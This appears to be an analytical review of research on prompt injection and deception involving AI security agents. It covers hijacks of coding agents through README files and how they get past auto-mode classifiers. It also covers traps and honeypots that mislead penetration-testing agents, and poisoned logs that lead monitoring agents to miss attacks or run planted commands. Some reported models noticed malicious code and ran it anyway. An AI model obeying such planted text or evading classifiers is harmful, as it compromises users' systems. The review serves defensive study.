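Friendly Fire falls between injection and deception. Milanov and Khlaaf call the README passage a prompt injection, but many honest projects give their contributors similar advice. The user had asked for security testing, and the project appeared to include a security test. The agent's main mistake was relying on a stranger's description of an unknown program. This may be why Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 found no injection when Milanov and Khlaaf asked them directly whether the code contained one.

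The design of auto mode may also have helped the attack. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, a newsletter article about the feature's launch, the classifier evaluates a command without receiving the results of the agent's earlier tool calls. This prevents a hostile file from manipulating the classifier, but the classifier may then receive little more than a request for security testing followed by a command to run a security script. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when it lacked context about the user's environment.

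Milanov and Khlaaf built the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the program and its supposed source code weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program didn't match that source code. Both models ran the program anyway. Better detection alone would not have prevented those hijacks, because the models did not treat what they had found as a reason to stop.

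Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but give neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. They also stopped once their program had run, without trying to gain further privileges or spread to other machines.

### The developers' replies and later changes

Milanov and Khlaaf informed both companies, although the attack fell outside the companies' rules for reporting vulnerabilities. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had not responded to its request for comment by publication. The Hacker News noted that there was no patch to wait for, that users had to switch on the vulnerable modes themselves, and that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind.

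Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published a month after Friendly Fire, announced that new sessions on several plans would use auto mode by default from 14 August. The post doesn't mention Friendly Fire, but it describes relevant changes, including a screening step that checks files and tool output for attempts to hijack the model and adds a warning when it finds one. This step might miss a README passage that looks like ordinary advice.

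Anthropic also strengthened the classifier after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it. The classifier then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%, and improved even on attacks Anthropic had never seen. This is better evidence than CAI's result of 0 out of 140, because Anthropic couldn't fit its changes to all the test attacks.

Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from another company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, and Anthropic's two other models in the test had the same result. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with auto-review, succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%).

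The comparison is limited evidence of how well auto mode works, because Anthropic's models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% with it switched off. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones. Anthropic adds that OpenAI had released a new version of auto-review since the test.

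Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wanted more independent confirmation and described a possible attack much like Friendly Fire. In it, a library's documentation would tell developers to download files with a particular tool before running the tests, and that tool would steal their data. Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent this.

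Independent researchers soon got past auto mode with other attacks. In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) got Opus 5 to download and run untrusted code in 6 of 10 trials with auto mode on. Johann Rehberger reported an attack that works 80% of the time against the same model and mode. As Willison describes it, the agent unpacks a downloaded archive, then runs code that unexpectedly loads a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

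Anthropic's response to Rehberger is the closest thing to a reply to Friendly Fire. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative". It described auto mode as a convenience with a best-effort classifier, which it doesn't expect to catch a deliberate chain of individually harmless steps. It said real protection comes from isolating the agent through the operating system and controlling its network access. Friendly Fire is also a chain of harmless-looking steps, so the same answer would apply.

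A user could switch auto mode off and approve each command manually, but both sides doubt that this helps much. Milanov and Khlaaf expect tired users to approve commands without reading them carefully. In the same August post, Anthropic describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among their normal ones. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Both figures probably overstate how well a person or a classifier would do against Friendly Fire, because running a project's security script doesn't look dangerous.

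AI Now's policy summary presents Friendly Fire as a warning against using such agents for defence at all. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts the flaw but rejects that conclusion. Mahammadli blames a setup in which one agent reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. Friendly Fire supports this narrower claim better, since Milanov and Khlaaf attacked only agents that could run commands.

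### Codex's default sandbox

In *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, Vaughan argues that Codex's default settings already block most of the attack. Vaughan writes that, by default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox without network access, can't change files outside the project, and asks the user before running a command. Vaughan bases this on documentation and reports no test.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that the sandbox has network access off by default and that the operating system typically confines the agent to the current project folder. With network access off, a hidden program could not open the kind of connection to its author that the command in the CAI attack would have opened.

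The part about approval appears to be wrong. OpenAI explains that, in the default mode for local work, Codex runs routine local commands inside the sandbox. Under the "on-request" policy, it asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. A script in the project folder could therefore run without anyone's approval. Auto-review doesn't change this. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the reviewing agent judges only requests to cross the sandbox boundary and that the sandbox stays on.

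The default settings would therefore probably let the hidden program run but limit what it could do. This protection is valuable, but the program could still change files in the project, including the code under review, and such changes can later have effects outside the sandbox. In a separate attack on Codex, Pillar Security used a command that needed no approval to alter a project's settings, so that the attacker's code ran when the user next compared versions of the files. Sandboxes can also have flaws that let a program escape.

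This is hard to reconcile with published accounts of Friendly Fire. Milanov and Khlaaf report that their program ran on the host machine, and The Hacker News adds that no sandbox restricted it. But Milanov and Khlaaf don't specify Codex's sandbox settings or whether the program reached the network or files outside the project. If the sandbox was on, their result for Codex is weaker than full control of the user's machine. If it was off, they weren't using the defaults that OpenAI describes. A harmless test could settle this by having the hidden program try to create an empty file outside the project folder.

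### From possible to likely

One successful hijack disproves a claim that an agent is immune to hostile text, but it doesn't measure how often hijacks happen. Researchers choose which attacks to publish, usually revise an attack until it works, and rarely report how many versions failed. Milanov and Khlaaf, for example, added the decoy source code because they expected Claude Code to be suspicious of the program without it.

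A published success rate applies only to the attacks used to measure it. Opus 5 in auto mode resisted all 720 attempts by Trajectory Labs but failed in 6 of 10 by veganmosfet. Both results can be correct because Trajectory Labs used many scenarios that it had prepared against an older model, whereas veganmosfet repeated one attack that was already known to work. Neither number estimates how often an ordinary user will be hijacked, which also depends on how many attackers try and how skilled they are.

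The missing success rate matters less to an attacker than to a defender. Suppose an attacker doctors a popular library and 1,000 companies have agents review it. If the hidden program runs in only 1% of the reviews, the attacker still gets into about ten companies. Each company faces a 1% risk from that review, which it might accept if the agent finds enough real vulnerabilities. At 80%, running the agent on outside code without isolating it first would be foolish. Friendly Fire and the fake login provider are consistent with either rate.

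## Experiments with attack agents in networks built to deceive them

A network's owner can defend against an attack agent by exploiting the same weaknesses that let websites and code libraries hijack security agents. Several groups have planted false or distracting text in test networks and counted how many attacks still succeeded. Their main aim is to protect the network, but their results also show how easily an attack agent is misled. Protection and deception should be measured separately, since an attack can fail either because the agent believed something false or because the defender fixed the vulnerability it needed.

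### Prompt injection as a defence

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, one of the first systems of this kind. Mantis sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an agent attacks a decoy, the reply contains a prompt injection that either disrupts the agent's work or gets it to open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Taking over the machine this way is the same kind of hijack that researchers later demonstrated on CAI. It can also count as hacking back, which limits who can use it.

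Injection has become a less dependable defence as models have improved. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues put a well-known injection on a decoy server and ran agents with five recent models against it 30 times. The injection asked each agent to reveal its model's name, and none did. In the 21 runs analysed for suspicion, the agents always recognised the text as an injection, and in 12 they then called the server a trap. A failed injection can therefore expose the decoy. An injection adapted to these models might work better, but most later defences rely on environment deception instead.

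### CHeaT: traps planted in advance

In *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (2024), Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky reported that early versions of their traps worked up to 90% of the time. They developed the idea further in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) and released CHeaT, a tool that plants the traps automatically.

They describe the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the agent responds. The defender plants text in places such as log files, web-page comments and service banners, without breaking anything or confusing legitimate users. The agent then explores and attacks, with no limit on steps, to try to gain full control of one machine. The defender succeeds by stopping the agent, slowing it enough for staff to respond, or detecting it. No human may help an agent that gets stuck, which favours the defender, since a real criminal could step in.

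The traps exploit seven weaknesses of language models:

- They favour famous vulnerabilities and textbook examples, which are common in their training data.
- They rely on what they read and often cannot check it.
- They lose track of important details in long inputs.
- They tend to follow one lead to its end before trying another.
- They sometimes invent facts, such as a password they have failed to find.
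- Unusual characters can change how they read a text.
- Their safety training can make them refuse to continue.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues derived 15 techniques from these. All but one, the use of very long outputs, rely at least partly on the agent's trust in what it reads.

| Technique | Intended result |
|---|---|
| False evidence, such as a log entry saying that all known flaws are fixed | Stop or delay |
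| Characters that hide text from a model but not from a person | Stop or delay |
| False version numbers | Stop or delay |
| A trail of clues leading away from valuable machines | Delay |
| Lures so obvious that a skilled person would avoid them | Detect |
| Fake passwords or links that models and people copy differently | Detect |
| A flood of false leads | Stop |
| Very long, useless outputs | Delay |
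| Files that refer to each other in a circle | Stop |
| Rare character sequences that make some models produce nonsense | Stop |
| Text that triggers a safety refusal | Stop |
| A prompt injection that changes the agent's task | Stop |
| Code that the agent runs on its own machine | Stop or detect |
| A script on the target that sets off an alarm when the agent runs it | Detect |
| Pointless heavy work, such as guessing passwords | Delay |

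Some of the effects were large. In all 20 trials, an agent given a folder with an enticing name followed its 250 nested subfolders to the bottom. A list of more than 2,000 files made every later step of another attack 60 times slower. All three penetration-testing agents tested could be led, without a prompt injection, to run untrusted code on their own machines.

To compare the techniques, the researchers put 249 deceptive texts into 17 kinds of material and showed the results to the three agents, each running on four models. Between 55% and 68% of the traps worked, depending on the model. However, a false-information trap could count as working once the information entered the agent's notes, even if the attack might still have succeeded. Rewording the traps as prompt injections helped in a few cases but usually made them less effective, because the models recognised the manipulation.

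They then had one agent, PentestGPT running on GPT-4o, attack 11 practice machines, three times each without traps and three times each with ten traps per machine. The agent never got in when the traps were in place, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate for the traps.

That figure includes four machines that the agent never broke into, even without traps. It broke in during 14 of the 33 runs without traps. It completed both the break-in and the later step to full control on only five machines. The drop from 14 successes to none is good evidence that the traps worked, but it comes from seven machines and one model that is now old.

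### What happened when the agent knew about the traps

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also gave PentestGPT several countermeasures. They trained some of these on 2,000 examples, half with traps and half without, and tested them on reworded versions of the same examples, which should have made the test easier for the agent.

| Countermeasure | Traps that still worked | Harmless material flagged as a trap |
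|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | – |
| Relevant excerpts from the paper | 78% | 9% |
| Examples of similar traps | 74% | 8% |
| Simple text classifier | 70% | 6% |
| Majority vote of all detectors | 14% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned model | 11% | 49% |
| Larger text classifier | 5% | 66% |
| Instructions describing the traps | 1% | 94% |
| Automatically optimised warning | 0.4% | 99% |

The agent either kept falling for most of the traps or became suspicious of a large share of harmless material. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues conclude that none of the countermeasures is practical. They calculate that even with the majority vote, an agent that meets ten traps has a 78% chance of falling for at least one.

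That calculation treats the traps as independent, and an attack can continue after the agent falls for one. The researchers also never sent the improved agents back to the 11 machines. An agent that wrongly ignores a quarter of what it reads could still get in if the machine contains several clues to the same flaw. The experiment shows a trade-off for GPT-4o, but not that the more cautious agents would fail.

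### Traps that respond to the agent

CHeaT's defender has to guess in advance what an agent will look for. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works against newer models. PentestGPT attacked 15 applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of real web applications with publicly known vulnerabilities, using four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. An application counted as exploited if at least one of three runs succeeded.

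Without a defence, the agents' attacks succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application. With 13 fixed traps based on CHeaT and other earlier work, they again succeeded in 29. Six of the traps did not fit what the agent was investigating, so it ignored them. It abandoned five others after one or two checks, and the remaining two did not distract it from an attack that was already working.

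AgentSnare instead creates its decoy as the agent explores. A program in front of the website advertises a maintenance login in places where penetration testers usually look. The login leads to a simulated computer. When the agent opens a file that does not exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent is currently investigating. Other software checks the file against everything the agent has already seen and then saves it, so the agent finds the same contents if it looks again.

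Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step, one model proposed several decoys and another, playing the attacker, reacted to each. The researchers kept the decoy after which the simulated attacker was most likely to continue exploring.

With AgentSnare in place, none of the 60 combinations ended in a real exploit. About half of the agents' tool calls went to the decoy, and 648 of their 724 claims of success were based on evidence from the decoy. Two existing honeypots were less effective behind the same maintenance login. Cowrie, which simulates a computer with prepared responses, left 19 combinations exploitable, and HoneyLLMd, which generates responses with a language model, left 13.

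A test with another attacking model suggests that decoys work better when they are consistent with earlier facts. That model exploited 6 of the 15 applications without a defence and 4 when a larger model improvised the decoys without AgentSnare's record of those facts. It exploited 1 when the larger model had the record, and none when the full system ran with its small trained model. These differences are only a few applications each, so the ranking is uncertain.

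Each run also had a limit of 200 tool calls. On average, about half of the calls still went somewhere other than the decoy, so an attacker allowed more calls might eventually exploit the real site.

### A trap that asks for the agent's key

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) reports a much smaller reduction from another responsive trap, a fake page placed beside one with a real SQL injection flaw. The fake page's responses depend on what the agent tries. Once the agent shows sustained interest, the page presents an API key (a password for a paid online service) as something the exploit needs. The agent may then fetch its own key and send it to the defender.

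The evaluation of the AgentTrap defence covered eight agents, each with two models, with three runs per agent-model pair. Without a defence, the agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%). With AgentTrap, they did so in 38 of 48 runs (79.2%), and the defender obtained an API key in nine of the 48 (18.8%).

Most of the effect came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, which accounted for six of the eight lost attacks and all nine stolen keys. When they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they sent their keys in all six runs and never exploited the real flaw. CAI did this despite instructions to check the target's responses for malicious content. The other six agents' successes fell only from 35 in 36 runs to 33.

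Some agents resisted because their models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a key. Another agent, Strix, runs its attack tools in a sandbox that has no access to the key, so it could not have sent the key even if its model had been fooled. This is good evidence for isolating keys, although isolation does not stop the agent from wasting time on the fake page.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

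AgentSnare and AgentTrap both leave the real vulnerability within reach and depend on the agent preferring the bait. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, removed this dependence in three steps:

1. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code, predicts where attackers will strike, and plans fake pages and secrets.
2. During an attack, a fixed program watches each visitor. It treats a visitor as an attacker if they open a fake page, use a fake password or send a recognisable attack to one of the predicted weak spots.
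3. The program sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site, which has a fake secret in place of the real one.

On 40 CVE-Bench tasks, the defence reduced Opus 4.8's successful attacks on the real site from 26 to 5. For ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals have used, successes fell from 20 to 0, though only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks not used to design the defence, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to 0.

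ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but against the copy, which it broke into on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The program had usually identified ARTEX within half a minute. In 28 of the 51 valid runs, the first decisive sign was an attack on a predicted weak spot, and in the other 23 it was a visit to a fake page or another decoy. Much of the protection therefore came from detecting attacks rather than from fooling the agent. Roh and colleagues did not test whether blocking a detected attacker would have worked as well.

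The agents' reports are a better measure of their judgement. ARTEX presented a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs against the basic defence and an expanded version of it. In five of those reports, it correctly labelled something else a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers used different software and instructions, so the models alone may not explain the difference.

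The defence also depends on the program recognising returning visitors. In the experiments, each attacker had its own connection to the site, so the program could always do this. A real attacker could change addresses and start again as a new visitor.

### Deception compared with fixing the flaw

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) asked whether deception prevents anything that ordinary repairs would not. The target was a small service whose debugging page leaked a real access key. In the first trial, Ghifiardi left the leak in place and put decoys elsewhere. A small local model ignored every decoy, read the key and exported the protected records within six requests.

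Ghifiardi then ran a larger experiment with another small model, using 20 sessions for each version of the service:

| Debugging page | Records exported | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a fake key that triggers an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak stopped every theft, so the fake key could not reduce thefts further, but it did let the defender identify the attacker. This supports Ghifiardi's advice to put bait where an attacker has to look. The experiment is not a fair test of whether deception can prevent attacks, because Ghifiardi's service had only one planted weakness and the repair removed it. Deception is more useful against flaws that the defender doesn't know about and so can't fix.

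In a later trial, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it found on the debugging page, and the system cut it off. The usual argument for honeypots, that only intruders touch them, is weaker when a company's own agents also explore and try things.

### Why the results differ so much

The studies use different targets and ways of counting, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The table gives the number of successful attacks on the real target.

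| Defence | Attacking models | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHeaT | GPT-4o | 14 of 33 runs | 0 of 33 |
| Fixed traps in the AgentSnare study | Four newer models | 29 of 60 combinations | 29 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | The same four models | 29 of 60 combinations | 0 of 60 |
| AgentTrap | Four models in eight agents | 46 of 48 runs | 38 of 48 |
| Gingerbread House | Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 tasks | 5 of 40 |
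| Gingerbread House | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in ARTEX | 35 of 60 tasks | 0 of 51 valid runs |

The AgentSnare study tested newer models than CHeaT did, which probably explains much of the gap between CHeaT's result and the failure of similar traps in AgentSnare. Newer models check a clue and move on when it leads nowhere. But AgentSnare also used web applications as targets instead of practice machines, and nobody has run the newer models on CHeaT's original machines.

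A trap's effect also depends on whether it responds to the agent. The best evidence is the AgentSnare study, which varied the traps while keeping the models, applications and budgets the same. Fixed traps did not change the number of exploits, but the responsive one reduced it to zero.

AgentTrap also responds to the agent, however, and most attacks got past it. One likely reason is that the real vulnerability in it was easy to exploit. An agent that quickly finds a working attack has little reason to explore a decoy, as Ghifiardi's first trial also suggests, while a longer search gives the defender more chances to lead the agent away. To test this, researchers would need to keep the trap the same and vary how hard the vulnerability is to exploit.

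An agent that wastes an hour on a decoy can still break in afterwards if the real target is reachable. Gingerbread House prevents this, provided it identifies the attacker before a working exploit reaches the real site.

### Agents that look for honeypots

Most of these agents had little or no help in recognising traps. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a penetration-testing agent that has such help. They compared two versions of it on 11 network layouts, using three local models. Both versions ran the same scans, but one also received known signs of particular honeypots and a rule for interpreting them. A typical sign is a login service that accepts any password.

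The models identified 19% of the honeypots without this help and 97% with it. The scans turned up the signs about equally often in both cases, so the help mostly improved how the models interpreted them. The false-alarm rate was 0.7%.

The false-alarm rate covers only SSH, a service for logging in to a computer remotely, because SSH was the only service with a genuine version in the test. About 86% of the honeypots imitated industrial equipment, and an agent that called every industrial device a honeypot would have scored perfectly on those. For SSH alone, the clues raised correct identifications from 68% to 98%, which is a clear improvement but a smaller one than in the headline figures.

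The clues also describe known honeypot programs, so they may not help with new ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested Rouxii, using GPT-5.4, against AgentSnare. It exploited none of the 15 applications, but this is weak evidence that AgentSnare stopped it, because it exploited only three without a defence. Of its claims of success, 78% relied on decoy evidence, compared with 97% for the ordinary GPT-5.4 agent. The test did not include an attacker that had studied AgentSnare and knew, for example, to distrust its maintenance login.

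Recognising a honeypot can also expose the defender to attack. Cordeiro and colleagues found a way to freeze one honeypot program while its network ports still appeared open, and a way to make another give false information to later visitors. They reported the flaws to the programs' maintainers.

### Deciding when to give up on a target

An agent that is unsure whether a machine is real must still decide whether to spend money on it. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, designed a policy for this. The agent first probes each machine and rejects those that look most like honeypots. It then gives the others a score:

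score = *bV* − (1 − *b*)*P* − *μc*

Here *b* is how genuine the machine looks, from 0 to 1, and *V* is the severity of its vulnerability on the same scale. Xie and colleagues set *P*, the penalty for entering a honeypot, at 0.438. The last term lowers the score as the agent spends money on the machine, where *c* is the amount spent so far and *μ* rises when the agent is using up its total budget too fast.

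Suppose the agent has not yet worked on either of two machines. One looks genuine (*b* = 0.9) and has a fairly severe flaw (*V* = 0.7), so it scores about 0.59. The other has a flaw of maximum severity (*V* = 1) but looks less genuine (*b* = 0.5), so it scores about 0.28. The agent attacks the first machine. After getting in, it checks whether the machine behaves like a real computer and leaves if it does not.

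Xie and colleagues tested the policy with an agent based on CAI on eight honeypots and 12 genuine machines. The first check rejected half the honeypots and none of the genuine machines. The table shows how many genuine machines the agent broke into and confirmed, averaged over three runs.

| Budget | Full policy | Equal budget per machine | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
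| $3 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| $5 | 3.66 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

With only three runs per budget, the difference between 3.66 and 3.00 is about two machines across all three runs. The agent could break into at most four of the genuine machines, so there was also little room for a larger gain.

The check after entry classified every machine correctly and cut the average amount wasted on a honeypot from $0.50 to $0.04. But it relied on whether a machine could send data out, which the researchers had allowed on the genuine machines and blocked on the honeypots. Many companies also restrict outgoing connections from real servers, so the check would probably be less accurate outside the experiment.

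### Identifying the agent behind an attack

Defenders can also use decoys for fingerprinting, that is, finding out which model and harness an attacker is using. This could help them connect separate attacks or choose traps that work on a particular model. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that offer something valuable, such as passwords, but first require the agent to take actions that reveal its identity.

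Some of the decoys request the name of the client's model as if this were a normal part of connecting. Others require a written explanation before releasing the passwords. Models differ in their wording, so a program can compare the explanation with samples from known models.

Identifying the harness takes other methods. Some harnesses hide parts of passwords before the model sees them, so defenders can plant several fake passwords in different formats in a decoy and record which one the agent uses. They can also leave a request unanswered to measure how long the harness waits before it times out, or check whether several requests arrive together or one after another.

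On the two decoys that combined names with writing samples, the method identified the right model out of 15 in 90–92% of runs. On another decoy, it identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. Most of the accuracy for models came from agents giving their names. On familiar kinds of agents and tasks, the method identified the right model from writing style alone only 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on the other, though random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

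Pasquini and colleagues then told agents running six of the models to give a false name. The name-based method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%, while the style-based method's fell only from 81% to 77%. They propose ignoring a stated name unless they have writing samples from that model. Doing so raised overall accuracy under deception to 79%. However, all the false names in the test belonged to models they had no samples from. An attacker could defeat this fix by claiming to be a model the defender has samples from.

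### Why better resistance helps both testers and criminals

Tools that help an agent withstand deception can help criminals as well as authorised penetration testers. Rouxii's clues for recognising decoys can keep a tester from wasting a client's money, but they can also help a criminal avoid setting off an alarm. Strix's sandbox protects a tester's key from an intruder who has taken over the client's server, but it would protect a criminal's key from the client too. The tools also spread easily. According to Roh and colleagues, ARTEX came out in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August. Its author withdrew it in October.

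Some measures help only authorised testers. A client can tell them where the decoys are, or stop its defences from automatically cutting the testers off. But a client who wants to know whether its staff would notice a real intruder may not want to do either.

Attackers can also use traps. An intruder who already controls a company's server could plant CHeaT's false evidence there, so that the company's own testing agent reports the server as safe. Resistance to deception may therefore matter more to testers than to criminals in one respect, because a criminal who steals a fake password can discover the mistake by trying it, but a client may simply believe a tester's false result.

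## Experiments with poisoned logs and alerts

An intruder can also plant false evidence for the agents that watch a company's logs. The intruder does not need access to the logs, because the systems under attack record much of what outsiders send them. Several groups have tested how often such text makes a language model overlook an attack or run a command the intruder chose.

### How an intruder's text reaches the log

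Visitors to a website control the address they request and the user agent, the string that identifies their browser, and a web server typically logs both. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that the intruder needs no extra step to poison the log, since the request that carries the attack can also carry the text meant to hide it.

Errors are especially useful to an intruder because applications often log the input that caused them. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, August 2025) presented a tool that targets a website with requests designed to fail, planting text in every field it can safely change. On a test social network, 120 requests left 29 records containing the text. The tool did not need to know in advance which fields the site logged.

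SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack in which the log records the planted text word for word even when the request containing it is blocked.

Sometimes an outsider can write a whole log entry. The monitoring services DataDog and Sentry accept error reports from anyone with the right token or address, and companies often leave these in the code of their web pages. According to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the security company Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed DataDog tokens and nearly 2,400 exposed Sentry addresses. An attacker with one can submit a fake error report with a fake fix.

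*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that an intruder can write any text they like to a decoy that accepts uploads, knowing that a defender will probably read it. Defenders who use decoys to trap attack agents may therefore expose their own agents to more hostile text.

### One log line, from request to verdict

Pandey and Bhujang give an example of a single log entry that produces a wrong verdict:

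1. The intruder sends a web request that contains an SQL injection. At the end of the requested address, they add a forged marker for the end of the logs and a forged verdict that the entry is benign.
2. The web server logs the full address.
3. The defender's software retrieves the entry and places it in a prompt that asks a language model for a summary.
4. The model writes that the entry shows routine traffic and has a benign classification.

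The experiment simulated the first two steps and ran the others on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The entry still contained the evidence of the SQL injection when the model read it.

If the agent can also make repairs, a poisoned log can lead to a harmful action. Pasquini and colleagues showed this with a GPT-4o agent that diagnoses faults in the test social network. They sent the site a request to follow a user, but in place of a username they put a false explanation of the site's errors and a recommendation to update the web server from a source the attacker had picked. The site logged that no such user existed and included the false username in the log entry. The tool's many failed requests also set off an alert, which started the agent.

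The agent read the logs at its fifth step. Its final diagnosis repeated the false explanation and recommended the attacker's fix. It also included the server's exact version number, which was not in the planted text and made the diagnosis look better researched.

This attack works mainly by deceiving the agent into believing it has found the cause of the fault. Pasquini and colleagues report that agents usually flagged ordinary prompt injections as suspicious. They also built a defence that removes user-supplied text from the logs before the agent reads them, and it blocked their attacks without making the agent worse at its job. This defence would suit a SOC agent less well, because the text of a request may be the only sign of an SQL injection.

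### False authority and forged structure

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang compared four kinds of planted text on three tasks: classifying a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. They tested each combination of text and task at four levels of protection, for 48 conditions. Each condition had 120 malicious log entries with planted text and 80 harmless ones without it, all generated by a program.

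Direct overrides, which tell the model to ignore its instructions, never got a malicious entry classified as benign and succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Planted text made to look encoded failed in every condition. These failures provide a rough baseline because they show that GPT-4o mini could recognise the attacks when the planted text did not mislead it.

The other two kinds were much more effective. One claims false authority, for example by posing as a note from a SOC administrator. The other forges structure, such as the end-of-log marker in the example above. The table shows how often they succeeded.

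| Task and planted text | No protection | Fields labelled as untrusted | Labels and keyword filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
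| Response, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, probably because a summary can mislead just by leaving something out. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as corrupted if it omitted the attack, accepted the planted instruction or reached a benign conclusion that the log contradicted. They report that none of the summaries corrupted by forged structure gave an explicit benign label, so software that looks for such labels would miss them all. Their own example appears to contradict this, since its summary calls the entry benign. The scoring of summaries may therefore be less exact than the percentages suggest.

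Across all four kinds of text and all three tasks, the average success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with fixed answers, the lowest average of any protection. But these averages include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. For the other two, shown in the table, the average fell from about 50% to about 23% with either fixed answers or the keyword filter, so neither protection was clearly better.

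Limiting the model to fixed answers even made one result worse. False authority succeeded in 15% of classifications when the model only had labelled fields, and in 33% when it also had to give a fixed answer. The difference is about 22 of 120 log entries, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang attribute it to the limit applying only to the output, after the model has read the false claim. Being forced to choose between two answers may then make the model more likely to answer "benign".

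They did not test this explanation, and it does not quite fit their setup, which offered three labels: benign, suspicious and malicious. Their software also applied the limit after the model had written its answer, so it may have caused some of the increase by changing uncertain answers to benign.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time against an unprotected classifier, but none succeeded against the real model. Their own results could be similarly wrong for newer models, because GPT-4o mini was already old when they tested it.

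### Logs that recommend commands

Many cloud agents fix the problems they find in logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested what such agents do when a log contains advice to run a harmful command. Shah placed 32 handwritten attacks and 10 harmless controls in error logs, software build reports and similar material in real Amazon cloud accounts. Most of the attacks looked like normal repair advice, with details such as a made-up procedure number. The test software intercepted the agents' commands before they could do damage.

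In April 2026, Shah ran each attack five times on each of eight models, for 160 trials per model. Shah mainly measured how often a model's first dangerous command exactly copied the planted one.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Flagged an injection | Ran the planted command when told not to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
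| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

Six of the attacks would have given the attacker remote code execution. Of the eight models, all but the two Claude models ran at least one of these, and Llama and Gemini did so in 29 of 30 trials.

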